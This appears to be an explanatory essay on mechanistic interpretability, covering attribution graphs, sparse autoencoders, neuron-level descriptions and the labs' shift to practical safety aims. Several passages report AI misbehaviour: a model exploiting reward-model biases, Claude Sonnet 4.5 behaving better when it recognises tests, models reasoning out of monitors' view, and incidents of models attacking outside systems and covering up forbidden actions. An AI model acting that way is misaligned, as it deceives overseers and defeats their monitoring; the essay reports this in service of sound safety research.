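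The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a language model with rebuilt activations inserted at a single layer usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, newer methods have brought no progress in understanding what the autoencoders miss, and the error may be irreducible. A mechanistic explanation with this gap is only a sketch, because nobody can describe part of what the network does.

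Sparse autoencoders also make it hard to trace how one feature affects another. Each feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the circuit between two features becomes too large to follow. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored an alternative called a transcoder. It approximates what a whole layer of neurons does to its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. A transcoder has more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time.

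### How to build an attribution graph

Anthropic used transcoders for the most ambitious attempt so far to trace individual answers through a commercial language model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which produces an "attribution graph" for one prompt at a time. It works as follows:

1. *Build a replacement model.* The researchers train a transcoder whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later layer of neurons. They then put these features in the place of the neurons and keep the original attention heads.
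2. *Add error terms.* For the prompt under study, they measure what the features miss at each layer and add it back. They also freeze the attention heads, so that each head looks where it looked in the original model.
3. *Draw the graph.* Each active feature becomes a node. An arrow from one feature to another has a strength equal to the first feature's activation times the weight that connects them. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
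4. *Prune.* They remove nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by only 20%.
5. *Group and label.* A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group related features by hand.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, the transcoder had up to 30 million features. Without the error terms, the replacement model only roughly copies the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts that the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top prediction for the next piece of text matched the original's half the time.

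With the error terms, the outputs match exactly, but this is no evidence that the graph is right, since the terms would correct any replacement model. Two models can also agree on a prompt but respond differently when someone changes a part. Because the attention heads are frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the heads moved it. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", yet the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend, which the method can't show.

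### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their introductory example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might do this as a person would, by first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

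The graph suggested that the model takes both steps. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Together these activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin". Other arrows ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seemed to use a shortcut as well.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital" directly, the model completed the sentence with something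 other than a capital.

They then asked about Oakland instead of Dallas and found the features that represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features at the same strength or more, the model answered "Sacramento". Substituting places that were not American states sometimes required stronger activation.

These results fit Craver and Kaplan's view of contrasts well. The answer was Austin rather than Sacramento because the "Texas" features were active, and it was a capital rather than something else because the "say a capital" features were active. Each explanation cites only the features that made the difference.

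Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The interventions hold the earlier layers at fixed values, so some of the effects on features are guaranteed to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most trust in effects on the model's output. Negative activations may also push the model into states it never enters by itself. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), transcoders of this type can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, because the pressure to use few features favours the shorter version. This happened in a small logical model with a known mechanism, and there is preliminary evidence of it in real language models. This bias towards shortcuts casts more doubt on the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" than on the two-step path.

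### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate depends on what they found satisfying, and it does not mean that they fully explained a quarter of the model's answers. The examples they published were successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

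Their account of addition is a good case, but it is still incomplete. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses parallel paths. One produces an estimate near 92, while another uses features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 to determine that the answer ends in 5. Combining them gives 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The two paths are probably real, but the graph doesn't predict exactly what happens when features in them are suppressed.

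Pruning a graph to its largest contributions may leave out the one that made the difference, because a small contribution can be decisive when the alternatives are close. In another case, the researchers studied a model that others had trained to satisfy the known biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. One of these biases was toward chocolate in recipes. When asked to name the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for the biases contributed only weakly to this answer, and features for other cooking topics contributed more. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

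The graphs sometimes show steps that are missing from the model's output, and Lindsey and colleagues hope that auditors will use them to look for deception or hidden goals. They warn that their present method would very probably miss the important computation, so failing to find a problem is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Other groups have since applied the method to open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list versions of it for small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

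### DeepMind's turn to practical aims

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Neel Nanda, one of the writers, had earlier worked out how a small network adds modulo 113. The team said it was disappointed by the progress of work on complete reverse-engineering, including its own. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, chooses a task on which it can measure progress, and tries the simplest methods first.

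They gave several reasons for doubting that near-complete reverse-engineering is within reach. The errors of sparse autoencoders show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, as GPT-2's backup heads do, which makes interventions hard to interpret. The behaviour that now matters most comes from large models that reason at length, use other programs and take many steps, but most existing techniques were built for much simpler cases.

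The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations. In hindsight, it didn't know how much a lower error mattered. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it can recall facts about someone.

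Their main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

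The experiment shows that people can correct a misleading test without knowing the mechanism behind it. It also explains a little, because the representation of being tested evidently affected the model's behaviour. But it doesn't show how the model recognised a test or how that changed its answers, so a complete explanation is not much closer.

Critics feared that practical targets would crowd out understanding. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argued that research on a model's interior requires extra resources but must compete with black-box methods, so the work that survives is whatever improves the measured result, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

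The DeepMind team's partial answer is that a practical task can itself test understanding. A researcher who claims to know why a model acted deceptively could test that claim by predicting the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. This would catch many false explanations. However, a correct prediction about prompts may require only a rule about inputs and outputs, so it can't replace tests of the model's parts. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe complete reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and don't call for an end to it.

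### Goodfire's challenge to superposition

Both the autoencoders and the attribution graphs were responses to the belief that neurons are hopelessly mixed. Cammarata, who had helped to find the curve detectors and now works at the AI start-up Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that this belief rested on a mistake. (Goodfire has a commercial interest in the subject. In November The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying the company or forming a partnership with it.)

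Cammarata re-examined the case that first suggested superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car feature in an image-recognition network that appeared to spread into several unrelated neurons for dogs. They assumed that later neurons would read out the combination, as in the example with A, B and C. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does this. The network seems to have been combining features in the ordinary way.

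Second, if networks mix unrelated things because they run out of neurons, smaller networks should mix them more. Cammarata retrained the same image-recognition network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the improved version 99 to 100% were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons for unrelated things.

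Cammarata thinks that when a neuron seems to respond to an arbitrary mixture of things, its responses have usually developed one from another. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think its responses were unrelated.

Neurons in language models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each direction separately, as a "pole". In Cammarata's preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles do one main job, though many also respond to a few closely connected things. About 7% do two related jobs, and Cammarata can't yet explain the other 2 to 4%. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different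 models, tools and criteria, so the difference doesn't show how much more interpretable models have become.

Cammarata offers the 90% figure only as a broad indication, and acknowledges that it depends on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and these responses could be counted as one job or three.

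### What the measurements show

Cammarata and colleagues published more systematic evidence in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. They tested whether the neurons are sparse, whether each has few roles, and whether a short description can predict what each one does.

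To measure sparsity, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, which would take a loss of 2.00 to about 2.06. This suggests that the model depends mostly on a small minority of strong activations. But Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders applies here too, because a given rise in loss means a larger drop in ability for a strong model than for a weak one.

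Researchers identified a neuron's roles by tracing which parts of the model activated it and which parts used its output, then grouping similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and described each one in plain language. Tigges and colleagues gave these descriptions to another model, which distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since the description "Colorado" would distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron actually responded to ski resorts.

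The simulation test is harder. Researchers ablate a neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse. A judge model then uses the description to predict how active the neuron should be at each point in a text, and the researchers substitute these predictions for the missing activations. The score is the resulting reduction in loss as a share of the largest reduction possible. If the ablation added 0.10 to the loss and at most 0.08 of that could be recovered, a score of 73% would mean that the description recovered about 0.058. The descriptions did score 73%, but only where the neurons were highly active. Tigges and colleagues found that weaker activations are harder to describe, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

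Independent evidence partly supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

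The main published objection concerns scale. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each piece of text. Larger models in a family needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which has about 36 times as many neurons:

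36 × 21.5 ÷ 37.9 ≈ 20

The number of neurons needed therefore rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left alone one always-active expert in their model. When inneratom-ai included it, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts text among its experts. inneratom-ai had not repeated that check on Goodfire's model or tested the claim that 90% of poles have a single function.

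testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different worry. Researchers originally wanted to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, so it matters which texts they use to judge whether a model is interpretable. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may fail in exactly those situations. The simulation results don't rule this out.

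If Cammarata is right even about most neurons, researchers can intervene on the network itself without a replacement model or error terms, which would remove one of the biggest weaknesses of attribution graphs. The evidence that many neurons have recognisable roles is stronger than the evidence that superposition is absent, since a network could have mostly neurons with recognisable roles and still store some features in overlapping patterns.

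### Whether describing neurons explains a decision

An explanation of a model's answer has to include what activated the relevant neurons on that occasion, what else contributed and how the contributions combined. A list of what each neuron does leaves this out. For example, knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't explain why the model named the evangelist, because the same neuron adds "John" when the question is about passwords. Of the five requirements, Goodfire's work helps most with finding real components. Its researchers also trace some of the connections around each neuron, but most of the work on organisation remains to be done.

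Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so the researchers describe facts as spread out but still readable. A description of several paths through these neurons could in principle explain a factual answer, though no single neuron would explain it.

The largest Gemma model needs 286,000 neurons to keep its predictions almost unchanged, but that count includes the neurons involved in grammar, spelling and the general topic. An explanation of why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" can leave out most of them, because they would have been equally active either way. inneratom-ai also credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. But a decision usually involves more than one piece of text. If a model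 writes several pages of reasoning before it recommends refusing a loan, an explanation has to connect what happened at thousands of points, and neuron descriptions alone don't provide those connections.

Neuron descriptions can be useful even when they fall short of explanations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text in open models. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model through further training. For that purpose, knowing which neurons changed may be enough.

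### Anthropic's change of aim

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic, whose researchers had pursued a complete account more than most, announced a change similar to DeepMind's. Lindsey wrote that the interpretability team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year the team had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

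Part of the reason was that a complete account had proved difficult. Another was that people may be losing an easier way to monitor models. Many systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents without waiting for a complete theory of the network. These include attacks by its models on outside computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

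The team is still pursuing explanation, and is also looking for ways to describe what a model is thinking "at different levels of abstraction". Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into ordinary text is proving easier than fully explaining the mechanisms. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

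A higher-level explanation, such as that a model misbehaved because it had concluded that nobody was watching, may answer an investigator's question better than a list of neurons, as with the hypothesis about synchronised groups of nerve cells. But it is hard to know whether such an explanation is true. According to *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, users of tools that put activations into words can't trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the tools can invent thoughts the model never had. Investigators can test a description by suppressing the state it refers to and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, as researchers did with Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. Even a successful test wouldn't show which parts of the network make up that state.
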